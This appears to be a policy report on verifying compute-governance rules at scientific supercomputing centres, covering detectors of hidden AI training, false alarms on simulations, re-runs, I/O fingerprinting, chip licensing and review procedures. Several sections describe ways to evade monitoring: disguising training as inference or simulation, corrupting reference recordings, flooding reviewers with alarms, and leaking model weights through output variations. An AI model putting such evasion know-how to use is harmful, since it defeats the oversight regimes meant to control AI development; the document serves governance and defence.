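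The same report should give the detection rate at the same cut-off, with its own confidence interval and separate figures for disguised training and for runs too small for the rule to cover. A detector that caught 285 of 300 training jobs would have a detection rate of 95%. Without the detection rate, readers could not tell whether the developers had reached a false-positive rate of zero by raising the cut-off until the detector flagged nothing.

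## Can a claim that a job is a simulation be checked?

A verifier can often confirm that a declared simulation ran, because anyone with the program and its inputs can run it again and compare the results. Showing that the same chips did nothing else is harder. One method compares a chip's readings with recordings of the declared work, and it caught almost all hidden training in a test on one chip. But it raises an alarm on every program it has no recording of, and research centres receive new programs all the time. None of the studies of these methods used a simulation as the declared work.

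### What leniency costs

A centre can spare scientists false alarms by exempting declared burn-in, ignoring known power cycles, or asking for stronger evidence before it questions a lattice project. Each measure makes the detector ignore some pattern of readings, so it would also miss undeclared training that produced the same pattern.

Rahman and Tajdari measured this effect with the disguise that makes AI training look like Fourier transforms or cryptocurrency mining. Hardening the classifier raised detection of this disguise from 18–27% to 100%. Detection still averaged 99.1% when they fitted the hardened classifier to the other disguises but not this one. In the same kind of test, detection of a second disguise that imitated other work rose from about 35% to 100%.

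These were small tests on single chips, with two variants of each disguise. The classifier's training data also included other disguises that may have resembled the one left out.

Disguise also slows training. Gargiulo and Kulp report that their four disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69%, so a disguised run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. Of the four language models they give figures for, the smallest, with 4 billion parameters, lost 39 to 69% of its speed, and the largest, with 21 billion, lost 28 to 48%. All four disguises imitated inference, so imitating a simulation could slow training more or less than this. Scher and Thiergart think a state could easily tolerate a 20% slowdown.

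Even with penalties of this size, someone could use a large scientific allocation for hidden training. The largest penalty would cut the lattice project's 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, measured by chip time, to about 4 × 10^24. That is four times the level at which the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would ban a run. A centre that trusted the project's description without checking it could miss a run of that size.

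### Comparing readings with a declaration

If an operator declares what a chip is doing, a verifier can ask whether the declaration is true instead of whether the chip is training. Scher and Thiergart suggested that an inspector could review the operator's code while measuring the chip's power, which would give a baseline for the approved work. Later, using only power readings, the inspector would check that the chip stayed close to that baseline.

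Kimpson calls this a signature check and tested it on the H200 with the clamped current probe. He declared three kinds of work: a language model generating text, the same model processing prompts, and an idle chip. The test has three steps:

1. Describe each five-second window by 25 measures of the shape of the current, and fit an isolation forest to the declared windows only. An isolation forest cuts the data at random, one measure at a time, and counts the cuts needed to separate a window from the rest. Unusual windows separate quickly and get a high score.
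2. Score separate recordings of declared work, and set the threshold so that 5% of those windows lie above it.
3. Raise an alarm by the same three-of-five rule as Kimpson's classifier, and end it after five windows in a row below the threshold.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of windows of training, including training hidden by five kinds of disguise, although it was fitted without any examples of training. On a separate test day, Kimpson also hid short episodes of training inside declared text generation, and the check detected all 188 episodes that he scored, with a median delay of three seconds. The test-day result is the stronger evidence, because the window figures come from recordings he made while developing the method.

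It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It raised none during the 0.475 hours of text generation, though the true rate for that work could still be as high as 6.3 an hour.

The alarm was on for 99.8% of the time the chip ran non-AI work. Those alarms were correct, because Kimpson had not declared that work. Hidden training, open training and non-AI programs all scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so a higher score doesn't make training more likely. An alarm means only that the work is undeclared. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation but doesn't by itself show a violation.

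### Loud and silent failures

The check depends on its recordings. When Kimpson left out all recordings of prompt processing, the check flagged every window of prompt processing. He calls this a loud failure because the alarms show the verifier that a recording is missing.

Other mistakes give no warning. In one test he fitted the forest to text generation alone but included idle time in the recordings that set the threshold. Idle time scored as highly unusual, which pushed the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786. The check then missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. A centre could make this mistake by accident if it added a new simulation code to the recordings that set the threshold but not to those used to fit the forest.

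A dishonest operator can also corrupt the recordings by training while the verifier makes them, and here too the check can fail without the verifier noticing. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recording and later test the monitor with work known to be training. That training should closely resemble the declared work, because a weakened check may still catch ordinary training but miss disguised training.

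### A centre with new programs every day

The signature check would flag an unrecorded simulation just as it would flag hidden training. Suppose that Perlmutter had recordings of the programs behind 70% of its jobs, and that the check flagged only the remaining 30%. At 2,440 jobs a day, it would raise about 730 alarms daily. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, at its published error rate for whole jobs, would raise about 73 false alarms. To do as well, the signature check would need recordings covering 97% of jobs.

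Recording a popular program once may not be enough, because its readings depend on the input, the number of chips and the software version. Kimpson used about 1.4 hours of recordings for three kinds of work, or nearly half an hour for each. At that rate, 1,000 combinations of program and input would take about 480 hours of witnessed recording on a single chip. He did not test how the amount or cost of recording grows as an operator declares more work.

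The recordings also have to span several days. The four-minute reference failed to match 29% of text generation on other days, and when two runs made two days apart under the same protocol each served as the reference for the other, 22% of windows were flagged. These figures overstate the problem for a full reference, because they come from a shorter one and a different flagging rule. The full reference, which drew on several days, flagged 0.6% of text-generation windows on the test day. Each flagged window was the first of its run, which is another reason to ignore a job's opening seconds.

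A centre could reduce the paperwork by declaring broad categories such as "molecular dynamics", but the check would then have to accept a wider range of readings. Kimpson's margin was already small with three kinds of declared work from one model. The closest hidden run scored at least 0.658, and the threshold could have been as high as 0.641 with other recordings of the same work. Non-AI programs scored in the same range as training, so a check fitted to accept many of them might also accept some training.

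A centre could also run both detectors. On the test day, Kimpson's classifier raised no alarms on the non-AI work that kept setting off the signature check. The centre could use the signature check for codes it has recorded and give priority to undeclared jobs that the classifier also flags. That would spare most new simulations, but it would bring back the drawback of leniency, because training that imitated a simulation well enough to pass the classifier would get low priority.

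### Other checks on a declared simulation

A verifier can also look for evidence outside the chip's readings. These checks differ in what passing them shows and in how much of the scientist's work the verifier sees.

| Check | What a pass shows | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating part of the job | The declared program and inputs give the declared result | Program, inputs and results, unless a trusted facility reports only pass or fail |
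| Testing the result | The result is correct | Inputs and result, but not necessarily the program |
| Logging data that enters or leaves | The traffic matches the declared jobs | Short fingerprints of the data, with the contents open only to a secure facility |
| Secure hardware | The chip ran an approved program | A signed statement |

None of these detects a second program running beside the declared one unless the verifier also accounts for the chip's time or energy.

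### Repeating part of the job

In the accounting scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre trusted by both sides could rerun some of the jobs listed in the operator's registry and, in principle, report only whether the results matched. They call such a facility "a tall order" and see the need for access to code as a major drawback, since AI developers guard their code closely. Many scientific codes are public, so an academic chemist might have little to lose. A drug company would be more reluctant to reveal its candidate molecules, and El Capitan runs classified calculations for the US nuclear weapons programme.

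The verifier can check a random sample instead of repeating everything. If an operator misdescribes a share p of its records, the chance that k random checks all miss the misdescribed ones is (1 − p)^k, the same formula that gives the rule of three.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) calculates that 3,200 samples would give about a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of its language-model inference. The total number of records hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

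Repeating 300 randomly chosen Perlmutter jobs a month would give a 95% chance of catching an operator who misdescribed 1% of all jobs. The sample would be 0.4% of the month's jobs and would take about 1,500 node-hours to repeat. But a hidden training run might be one very large job, which a random sample of jobs would probably miss, so it works better to sample node-hours. If falsely declared jobs used 5% of the node-hours, 59 randomly chosen node-hours would have a 95% chance of including at least one from those jobs.

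Repeating a simulation takes far more computing than repeating inference. Cankaya's 3,200 samples need about 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly what one Perlmutter node could perform in 55 minutes at peak FP16 speed. The verifier can save time by repeating only a stretch of a job, since many simulations regularly save their full state to restart after a crash.

### When the same program gives a different answer

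A repeated calculation may not match the original exactly, because computers round after every addition. Suppose a computer keeps four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001 after rounding. GPUs add many numbers in parallel, so the order of the additions can vary between runs, which can change the last digits.

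Cankaya found that language-model inference repeats bit for bit if the verifier knows the chip model, the exact model weights, the software versions, how the chips shared the work, and how many requests the chip processed together. The exceptions he found used atomic operations, in which parallel threads add to one shared total in whatever order they finish. Software versions matter, since an update to Nvidia's programming platform changed a model's intermediate values by 1 to 5%. When everything matches, the rounding errors are useful evidence because they identify the hardware and software that produced the result.

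He tested only inference, and simulations may be harder. Programs that add up the forces on each atom often use atomic operations or divide the work between chips differently from one run to the next. The motion of the atoms then amplifies any resulting differences. If two copies of a simulation start with a difference of one part in ten million, about the rounding error of FP32, and the difference grows 2.7-fold every picosecond, the positions of individual atoms in the two copies are unrelated after about 16 picoseconds. A simulation that runs 580 steps per second, each covering 2 femtoseconds, reaches that point in 14 seconds.

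A verifier can still compare the first few thousand steps after a saved state, with a tolerance that widens as the two runs drift apart. Over longer stretches, averages such as temperature and pressure should match, but this is weaker evidence because a shorter simulation could produce similar averages. Programmers can also remove the cause of the drift by adding forces as integers, whose total does not depend on the order of addition.

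### Testing the result instead

Some scientific results are much easier to test than to produce. The table compares the work involved, using the runs and codes described earlier.

| Work | Test | Effort compared with the job |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-precision Linpack on Aurora | Recompute the error b − Ax | About one 19-millionth of the operations |
| Lattice solve with 500 iterations | Apply the operator once to the solution | About 1/500 |
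| Electronic structure | Run one more iteration from the final electron distribution | One iteration |
| Climate or molecular dynamics | Repeat a stretch from a saved state | Depends on the stretch |
| Burn-in | No result worth testing | Not applicable |

Linpack is the easiest case to check. The program generates its matrix by a fixed rule, so the verifier can recreate the matrix and needs only the solution. Burn-in is the hardest, because the verifier can't tell from the results how long the test ran.

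A correct result also does not show how much computing the job used. The operator might have used a faster method than the one declared, or computed the answer earlier on another machine. Re-running part of the job lets a checker estimate how long the whole job should have taken. If that estimate is accurate to 10%, up to two GPU-hours of an average 20 GPU-hour Perlmutter job could be unexplained. For the lattice project, 10% is 300,000 node-hours, or about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP by chip time. The largest projects therefore need the closest accounting, which a sample designed to catch many small false jobs would not provide.

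### Work hidden beside the declared job

Even if the declared job ran exactly as described, the chip may have done other work at the same time. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work a verifier with a trusted power meter could not rule out. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied, the location of the data and the supply voltage. The verifier cannot see these, so a range of workloads could explain the same reading.

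Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The hidden work, as a fraction of what the chip could do in the declared number format, is at most the smaller of

(h × (r₁ − r₂) + z) / r₃ and (1 − h) × g.

Here r₁ and r₂ are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, r₃ is the lowest energy per hidden operation, and z is the uncertainty about the chip's other power use, divided by its full capacity. The factor g is how fast the chip runs the hidden work's number format relative to the declared work's format. The first expression limits hidden work based on energy, and the second based on the chip's free time.

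Measurements on A100s gave r₁ = 2.19, r₂ = 1.10, r₃ = 0.51 and z = 0.13 picojoules per operation for declared FP16 work and hidden 8-bit work, with g = 2. For a chip that is half busy, the energy limit is 1.3 and the time limit is 1.0, so the meter cannot rule out as much hidden work as the chip could do in FP16 over the whole period. The worst case over all values of h is 1.16. This is an upper limit, and a real program might not be able to reach all the extremes at once, but the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 without changing the total energy.

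Re-running the job narrows the range r₁ − r₂ only if the verifier observes the conditions of the original run, such as the clock speed. With every restriction that Kimpson and colleagues considered, the limit fell to 0.059, which still leaves about 6% of the chip's capacity unaccounted for.

The measurements used matrix multiplication, so they do not transfer directly to simulations. Kimpson and colleagues expect the location of the data to matter much more for programs limited by memory, which would widen the range. The verifier needs more than the program's name, as a rough calculation shows. By Kimpson and colleagues' figures, every 10 watts the verifier cannot explain could run a hidden program at about 4% of an A100's peak FP16 speed. About 85% of VASP jobs on Perlmutter averaged between 107 and 220 watts per GPU. A verifier who knew only that a job ran VASP could not account for up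 to 113 watts, enough for nearly half of the chip's peak speed. If a re-run predicted the power to within 10 watts, the hidden program could reach only about 4%. It would also have to compete with VASP for time on the chip, so it would probably run slower than this in both cases.

### Watching what enters and leaves

A hidden training run is of limited use if nobody can get the model out. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device on the links between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes hashes of all traffic, which are short fingerprints that change if the data change, and sends only these to the verifier. The operator keeps the data and, if the verifier challenges a hash, must supply the matching data to a separate secure facility, which replays the computation that supposedly produced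 them. Optical splitters let the operator confirm that only hashes reach the verifier.

The researchers have not built the device, which they designed for companies that serve language models to customers. The site would need physical monitoring to rule out other links. The device would detect results leaving the site, not hidden computing, so a model that stayed inside could go unnoticed. Even with careful replay, the researchers estimate that a site with 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second through small variations in the model's output, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

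Research centres fit this design less well than commercial inference sites. Their outside users move large files in both directions, so volume alone would not reveal that a file contained a model. A climate simulation that saves 8 gigabytes every ten minutes produces about as much data in three hours as a model with 70 billion parameters takes up at two bytes each. If rerunning the simulation does not reproduce its output bit for bit, the secure facility also cannot confirm every digit of a file that leaves. However, the operator would have to store only what crosses the boundary, and scientists often analyse their output on site.

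Secure hardware could make some of this unnecessary. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a protected area of a chip could prove to a regulator that, for example, a workload's total training compute is below a threshold, without revealing the model. The paper describes Nvidia's version for the H100 as the most relevant today, because the protected area is on the AI chip itself, but rates the approach as still needing research. Scher and Thiergart describe an alternative in which a separate secure processor sits beside the chip in a tamper-proof box and compares snapshots of the chip's memory with the declared work. They estimate that one version could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips.

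The simplest statement to prove about a simulation would be that the chip ran an unmodified copy of a public program. A verifier could read that program once and accept it for every user. Scientists who write or modify their own code would benefit much less, because someone would still have to inspect each new version.

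## How should a wrongly flagged scientist be cleared?

Staff at the computing centre should use records they already hold to clear most wrongly flagged scientists, and the flagged job should keep running while they check. Exempting whole institutions would take less work, but someone could then hide AI training at an exempt institution. If chips slowed down or locked themselves after an alarm, scientists would lose hours or days of computing over a check that takes ten minutes.

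### What an alarm should start

An alarm should start an inquiry, as it does in the nuclear inspections that Kimpson takes as a model. The operator may have made an honest mistake or had a good reason to depart from its declaration. A verifier should also judge each alarm in light of how many false alarms the detector normally raises.

According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, often responds to ambiguous findings by measuring a facility's nuclear material again, which is slow and costly. Used chip-hours leave nothing to measure, so reviewers at a computing centre depend on job logs, telemetry and saved results. The centre therefore has to keep these for any flagged job.

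### Three ways to spare legitimate users

| Approach | Who decides | Main cost | Main abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt an institution | Legislators or a regulator, once | No detection at the exempt site | A developer trains a model there |
| Allowlist a program or project | Centre staff or a verifier, for each entry | Checking every new version or project | A training run passes as an approved one |
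| Exempt nobody and review alarms quickly | Centre staff, for each alarm | Staff time every month | A developer floods the reviewers, or officials use reviews to pry |

US export controls have an equivalent of each approach. The Department of Commerce can name a foreign company as a validated end user, which may then receive certain controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. A licence exception covers any shipment that meets published conditions, and the exporter judges whether it qualifies. Otherwise, officials decide on each application. A January 2026 rule lets them review, case by case, exports to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the US think tank IFP, estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

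How well these permissions work depends on how much the government knows about what happens after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the controls assume someone can verify a chip's end use but provide no way to do it. An exemption for scientists has the same weakness if nobody checks what the exempt chips do.

Exempting an institution is the worst of the three options for this reason. Some laws already exempt academic research, but the lattice project's allocation alone could train a model with about 10^25 FLOP. Heim and colleagues warn that a cloud company with close ties to an AI developer has strong incentives to collude in false reports. A national laboratory that trains language models on its own supercomputer has a similar conflict of interest.

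An allowlist should identify each program by a hash of its file, because a user can give a training script the name of a chemistry code. But the hash changes whenever someone recompiles the program, and some programs run whatever instructions the user supplies. Approving the Python interpreter would approve most AI training, and even the molecular dynamics code LAMMPS can run Python scripts.

Cleared projects are easier to list than cleared programs because computing centres already review projects. An entry could expire with the project's allocation. It should lower the priority of an alarm without deleting it, and staff should review the project again once its flagged computing passes a set amount. Otherwise a team could get approval for a simulation and then train a model.

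Reviewing every alarm doesn't weaken detection, but a developer could exploit the process by running harmless programs that resemble training to hide a real run among hundreds of alarms. Grouping alarms by project would make this tactic less effective. Officials could also use reviews to investigate work unrelated to AI. O'Gara and colleagues caution that government surveillance through hardware could suppress legitimate activity.

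The best arrangement is probably to exempt no institution, list approved projects for a limited time, and review the remaining alarms in steps.

### A review in five steps

Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier could respond to ambiguous evidence by first asking for clarification, then investigating the facility or activity more closely, and then using methods that reveal more of the operator's work. The verifier would demand that the operator switch off its chips during the inquiry only in extreme cases. Heim and colleagues would let the cloud company ask the first questions and report to the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, so most innocent cases would never reach a regulator.

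A research centre could combine these ideas in five steps, from least to most intrusive:

1. Scheduler record. Staff look up the job's size, duration, program and project, and add up the project's flagged chip-hours. Most jobs fall far below any compute threshold even if they are training.
2. Allocation proposal. Staff compare the job with the plan that the centre approved. The proposal may describe a simulation, or the training of a scientific model that the rule does not cover.
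3. Questions to the user. The scientist explains the program and input, and can point to output files.
4. Sample re-run. Staff repeat part of the job from a saved state, with the detector running.
5. Inspection. Someone from outside the centre reads the code, searches storage for trained models and interviews the people involved.

The re-run tests the alarm as well as the results. If the declared program sets off the detector again when it runs alone, it explains the alarm. If it doesn't, the original chip may have been running something else, and the case for an inspection is stronger. A single re-run isn't conclusive, because readings vary from day to day.

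Baker and colleagues also suggest that an operator could avoid the problem by moving non-AI work to ordinary processors, or by doing the task with a neural network so that a verifier could check it as AI work. The scientist would then have to rewrite the code or accept an approximate answer in place of the simulation.

One of their proposals would be harmful here. To deter a state from accumulating many ambiguous violations, they suggest imposing part of a penalty, or imposing a penalty with some probability. Detector errors probably cluster in particular programs, so an honest team whose code triggers them could collect hundreds of ambiguous findings in a month. Any such penalty should depend on the number of distinct unexplained causes, not the number of alarms.

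### The cost of 300 alarms a month

Suppose a centre receives 300 alarms a month. The table's times and the number of cases that reach each step are assumptions, chosen to show which steps take the most time.

| Step | Alarms that reach it | Staff hours per alarm | Total staff hours | Wait per alarm | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler record | 300 | 1/6 | 50 | 1 hour | 300 hours |
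| Allocation proposal | 120 | 1/2 | 60 | 4 hours | 480 hours |
| Questions to the user | 60 | 1 | 60 | 2 days | 2,880 hours |
| Sample re-run | 12 | 8 | 96 | 5 days | 1,440 hours |
| Inspection | 2 | 80 | 160 | 20 days | 960 hours |
| Total | | | 426 | | 6,060 hours |

The work would occupy between two and three full-time staff. The two inspections would take more than a third of their time. Almost half of the waiting comes from questioning scientists, who take days to answer email. A centre could shorten that wait by asking for the program and input when the user submits the job.

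Scientists wait an average of 20 hours if the centre holds each job until it clears the alarm, but lose only the time they spend answering questions if the jobs keep running. Letting jobs run would also let a hidden training run continue, and an inspection would not end until almost four weeks after the alarm. A run on nearly all of Aurora could pass 10^25 FLOP in about ten days at the speed of the mixed-precision Linpack record. The centre should therefore let flagged jobs continue only until the project's flagged computing approaches the rule's threshold. Few simulations would reach that point before staff finished the early steps.

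Grouping alarms also saves time. If one chemistry code causes 200 of the 300 alarms, a single careful re-run could settle most of those 200. If the other 100 are cleared at the same rates, the remaining work would fall to about 142 hours.

But Rahman and Tajdari's detector would raise about 136 alarms a day on Perlmutter, counting both false and correct ones. Reviewing them all with the same procedure would take about 36 full-time staff, which no centre could provide, so size limits and persistence rules have to remove most alarms before people see them.

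### When the chip acts on the alarm

Some proposals would let chips enforce a rule directly. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) develops offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has a valid digital licence. A regulator could disable smuggled chips, or stop dangerous work, by declining to issue new licences. Baker and colleagues discuss a more ambitious version called a compliance-locked chip, which would not run forbidden work. If its automatic check wrongly classified a climate model as AI training, the model would not run at all.

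The next table compares responses to the 73 false alarms a day estimated for Perlmutter. It assumes that each flagged job would normally use 20 GPU-hours, the average for jobs not identified as AI, and that a log check takes ten minutes.

| Response | Daily loss |
|---|---|
| Report each alarm to staff | 12 hours of staff time |
| Stop each job halfway, on average, and start again | 730 GPU-hours |
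| Slow each job to a fifth of its speed from the start | 5,840 GPU-hours |
| Withhold licences from the whole centre for a day | About 48,000 GPU-hours of non-AI work |

The figure in the last row is so large because a licence applies to a chip, not to the person using it. Withholding licences over one suspicious job would also stop everyone else's work on those chips.

An automatic slowdown hurts large simulations most. The 512 chips in the lattice example have to combine their dot products in every iteration, so one slow chip holds up the other 511. If an automatic rule wrongly slowed each chip on one day in a thousand, and the errors were independent, at least one chip would be slowed on about 40% of days (1 − 0.999^512), delaying the whole simulation.

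Some delays also cause losses that cannot be recovered. A weather centre has to finish tomorrow's forecast today, and a job slowed to a fifth of its speed may reach the scheduler's time limit with most of its work undone. Heim and colleagues suggest that a cloud company could slow or limit a workload until it has the necessary approval, much as a bank temporarily flags a transaction. But the bank can release the money later, while lost computing time cannot be recovered. Their advice to keep verification separate from enforcement suits scientific centres better, because a person then decides whether an alarm should lead to a penalty.

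Hardware designers could build in some of that separation. Baker and colleagues mention proposals that require several parties to approve any enforcement. They also describe a version of licensing in which the operator's own chips grant the licences and the verifier sees each request but cannot refuse it. The verifier could then ask questions after a false alarm but could not shut down the centre.

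*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licences that give each chip a FLOP budget and shut the chip down or slow it severely once the budget is used up. These licences do not need a training detector, and they would leave many simulations unaffected if the chip counted actual arithmetic. A budget of 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP would let an H100 train at half its peak FP16 speed for 30 days. The heat simulation does so little arithmetic that it would take about 24 years to use up the same budget. If the chip counted busy time instead, it would cut the simulation off after a month. Linpack or a burn-in loop would use up the budget quickly even if the chip counted actual arithmetic.

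### Hardware limits that spare simulations

A rule could also limit the hardware in ways that hinder training more than other work. Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND working paper by Kulp and others on locking chips into "fixed sets" that are impractical for large-scale training. Chips communicate at full speed within a set, but their links to chips outside it are capped at a low speed. Jobs that fit within one set, such as many electronic-structure calculations, would run normally.

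The effect on larger simulations would depend on how much they communicate. Suppose each set is a server with eight chips, and a regulator picks a limit that makes the 70-billion-parameter training example ten times slower. That run sends 17.5 gigabytes out of each server per one-second step, so the limit would be 1.75 gigabytes a second.

| Work on many servers | Traffic needed per server | Effect of the limit |
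|---|---|---|
| Training, one step a second | 17.5 GB/s | 10 times slower |
| Lattice solver | 16 GB/s | About 9 times slower |
| Climate model, one exchange per time step | 0.75 GB/s | None |
| Climate model, three exchanges per time step | 2.2 GB/s | Up to a quarter slower |

The climate rows assume eight chips arranged four by two, the 2-megabyte boundary messages calculated earlier, and 30 time steps a second. A lattice physicist would lose almost as much speed as the AI developer, who might recover some by letting each server train alone for many steps.

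Other designs would slow particular kinds of work inside the chip. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object that a full shutdown also disables harmless work, and propose reducing the chip's memory resources by degrees. They simulated an A100 running the matrix operations of language models. Cutting the shared cache to an eighth of its size slowed prompt processing by up to 80% but barely affected text generation. Making the cache slower to respond slowed text generation but barely affected prompt processing. Their design relies on a separate detector to trigger the slowdown, so a false alarm would still slow the chip.

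The design can target one phase of language-model inference, but it would not necessarily spare science. Training, like prompt processing, consists largely of dense matrix products, so a regulator would probably cut the cache to slow it. That would also slow Linpack and dense-matrix chemistry, which rely on the same kind of computation.

Some grid codes would slow down too. The heat simulation needs to keep about three layers of its grid in the cache. With 1,024 by 1,024 cells per layer in FP64, three layers take 25 megabytes, which fits in the A100's 40-megabyte cache but not in an eighth of it. Each cell would then need three reads from main memory instead of one, plus the usual write, so the code would run at half speed. A programmer could avoid this by working through the grid in smaller blocks, but only after finding the cause of the slowdown.

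Designers can also build the difference into the chip permanently. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* shows how rules based on a chip's architecture could produce gaming chips that are inherently poor at AI. The effect on scientists depends largely on which part the rule limits. On an A100, halving the memory bandwidth would halve the speed of the heat simulation, while the FP16 matrix product with an intensity of 256 FLOP per byte would keep 64% of its peak speed. Cutting the tensor cores to a tenth of their speed would slow training severely without affecting the heat simulation. It would also slow Linpack, chemistry codes that use tensor cores, and scientists who train their own models, so a centre would still need some unrestricted chips.

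### Confidential work

The later steps of a review reveal more than some scientists can share. A team with unpublished results may fear that a reviewer from the same field will use them. The centre can reduce this risk by having its own staff, who have already seen the proposal, handle the early steps, and by letting the team object to a particular outside inspector.

Hospitals also face legal limits. Baker and colleagues note that storing medical data for verification could lead to leaks and conflict with data-protection law. They suggest that data owners could keep their own records and supply them on request, or that operators could store only a small random sample for a few days. The centre could also repeat part of a medical job inside the hospital's secure system and report only whether it matched the original. Re-running the program on invented patient data would show that the code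 is a simulation, but not that the original job used that code.

Baker and colleagues observe that a verifier could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. A hospital that cannot lawfully hand over patient records would then look guilty. The rules should let it offer other evidence, such as results from re-running the flagged computation on its own premises, before the verifier presumes a violation.

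Defence work is the hardest case. Staff with security clearance can review classified jobs on the El Capitan supercomputer for their own government, but a rival state would not trust their word, and the United States would not show it the code. Baker and colleagues propose tests that reveal only whether the work complies, but many of the technologies these tests need don't exist yet. Until they do, an international agreement would have to exclude such machines or accept weak evidence about them. Excluding them would bring back the institutional exemption for the sites where a state could most easily hide a large training run.

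### Appeals and published error counts

Heim and colleagues include a process for appeal and corrective action in their outline of a wider licensing scheme for AI developers. Scientists need one too, because a detector that misclassifies a code will probably do so again. The centre should tell the scientist which job and which hours triggered the alarm, and someone who did not handle the original case should hear the appeal. If the appeal succeeds, the centre should restore any lost computing time and add recordings of the code to the detector's examples, so that the team doesn't have to keep appealing over the same code.

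A scientist needs evidence to appeal, but following the advice to delete sensitive data within days could destroy it. The centre could keep a flagged job's telemetry and job log until the appeal deadline passes, and delete the records of other jobs on the normal schedule. Telemetry contains no patient records or molecular structures, so keeping it is less risky than keeping the job's data.

Centres should also publish how many alarms they received, how many ended at each step, how long scientists waited, and how many alarms turned out to be breaches. They should count false positives and out-of-scope training separately, because the two need different remedies. If a centre fully investigated 300 independent alarms and found no breach, the share of breaches among its alarms would be below about 1% at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. A regulator could then judge whether the alarms were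 worth two or three salaries, and a flagged scientist would know how rarely an alarm meant a breach.

Publishing too much detail about cleared cases would help someone trying to hide a training run. For example, a list of the programs that reviewers most often clear would show a developer which ones to imitate. Counts of false alarms by scientific field, published a few months late, would reveal less and still show whether one group of scientists receives most of them.
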